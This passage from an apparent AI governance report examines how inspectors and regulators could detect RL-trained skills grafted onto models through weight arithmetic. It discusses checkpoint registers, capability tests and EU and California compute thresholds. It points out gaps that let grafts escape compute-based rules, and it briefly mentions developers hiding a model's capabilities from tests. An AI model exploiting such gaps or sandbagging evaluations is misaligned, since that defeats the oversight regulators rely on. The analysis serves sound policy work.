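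National compute accounts would not cover donor models trained abroad. Monitoring chips worldwide would close part of this gap. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could cover 10 million chips for runs of 10²⁵ operations, fewer than the 280 inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But most RL runs use far fewer operations. And if the donor is a public model, its maker may have trained it openly and legally. Inspectors could then account for every chip in the world and find no violation, because chip accounts would not show that another developer had used the model.

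### Registers of checkpoints

A register of every checkpoint a developer holds would cover that case. Each entry could contain a hash of the weights, the date, the checkpoints used to make the model, and whether the developer trained, merged or downloaded it. The entry for a grafted model would need to name the recipient and both donor checkpoints. An inspector could repeat the arithmetic in minutes and compare the result with the released model, which is much easier than repeating a training run.

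Registers resemble the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium and plutonium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses that comparison and warns that all such analogies have significant limits. The main limit here is that removing nuclear material from a store leaves less than the accounts record, while copying a checkpoint leaves the original in place. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision and fits on a cheap memory stick. An inspector therefore can't prove that a register is complete by checking its entries.

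Other evidence can expose models missing from the register. If chips log fragments of weights, each fragment should match a registered checkpoint, and storage backups, job logs and download records should match the register too. Employees may also know about an omitted model, and California's frontier AI bill, SB 53, protects employees of frontier developers who report certain risks or breaches, according to a State Assembly analysis. A developer that signs an incomplete register has made a false statement, whereas without a register it could leave out siblings it was never asked about and still say it had answered every question truthfully.

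When the possible donors are public, inspectors can supplement the developer's register by comparing the released weights with every public RL-trained model of the same family. This search can fail if a donor's starting checkpoint isn't public or if the developer used a model that is no longer online.

### Testing the skill itself

For some purposes it doesn't matter how a model acquired a skill. If the concern is that a model can carry out long tasks with software tools, inspectors can give it such tasks and measure how many it completes. They would use the same test for a grafted agent and an agent trained directly by RL. The test works equally well for private, public and foreign donors, and it doesn't require access to the developer's training data.

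The tests need to resemble the work that raises concern, so a function-calling test like BFCL isn't enough for agents. Inspectors also need to use suitable prompts and tools, since a partly transferred skill may appear only in some formats. Shavit suggests including tests where the inspector fine-tunes the model on a particular task, which could bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss.

A low score is still weaker evidence than a high one. Choi and colleagues warn that developers can hide a model's capabilities from tests that look only at its answers. Inspectors also have to know that the model they are testing is the one actually in use, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes the authenticity of evaluations one of its three policy goals.

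A verifier can enforce a rule that applies above a certain level of skill without knowing how the model was trained, but still needs the training records to enforce a rule that restricts RL itself, because a high score doesn't show how the model got the skill.

### How European and Californian rules count a merge

Current laws mostly use training compute to decide who has to comply. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies the Act, say that when a developer combines model weights, this total should include the compute used to train those weights.

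A developer that trains its own sibling model with RL and grafts the result should therefore count the RL run, even though the run never updated the released model. For distillation, the guidelines exclude the compute used to train the parent model but include the compute used to generate training answers, unless those answers are publicly accessible. So two developers could give their models the same RL-trained skill, one by grafting and one by distillation, and report different compute totals.

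The guidelines don't cover how to count the compute used to train a shared ancestor. Suppose pre-training took 8 × 10²⁴ operations and RL on a sibling took another 1 × 10²⁴. If the developer counts pre-training once, the total is 9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold. If it counts pre-training separately for each sibling, the total is 1.7 × 10²⁵, well above it. Counting it once seems more sensible, since the developer ran it only once.

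Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. The guidelines treat that company as the provider of a new model if its modification used more than a third of the original training compute, though this threshold is only indicative. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

This threshold can miss a large change in ability made by a graft. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The guidelines' approximation of six operations per weight per token gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold for a modifier is 2.4 × 10²³. Grafting a public RL change takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2.4 × 10¹⁰ operations, which is one ten-trillionth of the threshold.

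It's unclear whether the modifier must also count the donor's RL. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute as compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model", and the donor's RL updated a different model. The passage on merging concerns cumulative compute, which is the measure for systemic risk. But this may make no difference, because if the RL run took 1% of the original training compute, counting all of it would bring the modifier to only 3% of the threshold.

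The Commission could treat such a case differently. The one-third figure in the guidelines is an indicative criterion for a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A regulator could argue that a graft that turned a chat model into a capable agent was a significant change, however little compute it used.

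Documentation may be more useful than compute figures for exposing an undeclared donor. According to the European Commission's FAQ, providers must document the training process, data and computational resources, and give this information on request to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. If a provider left out the donor, its documentation would be incomplete. However, many open-source models without systemic risk are exempt, and public donors are easiest to find in open-weight families.

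Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) confirms that the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, became available on 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when discussions are not enough. These discussions would be a good time for the Office to ask which other models contributed weights to a release.

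California's SB 53 uses a higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modifications applied to the model. RL on the released model clearly counts, but it is less clear whether RL on a sibling does. A regulator could treat the graft as a material modification and include the RL run behind it, while a developer could argue that only the final weight addition was applied to this model.

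The difference would matter only near the threshold. The law covers a developer whose base model already took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, with or without the graft. A model far below the threshold stays outside the law even if a graft makes it a much better agent, because legislators narrowed the bill to exclude such models, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* reports that most of the duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. A small company that grafted a public RL change onto a modest open-weight model would probably have no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone.
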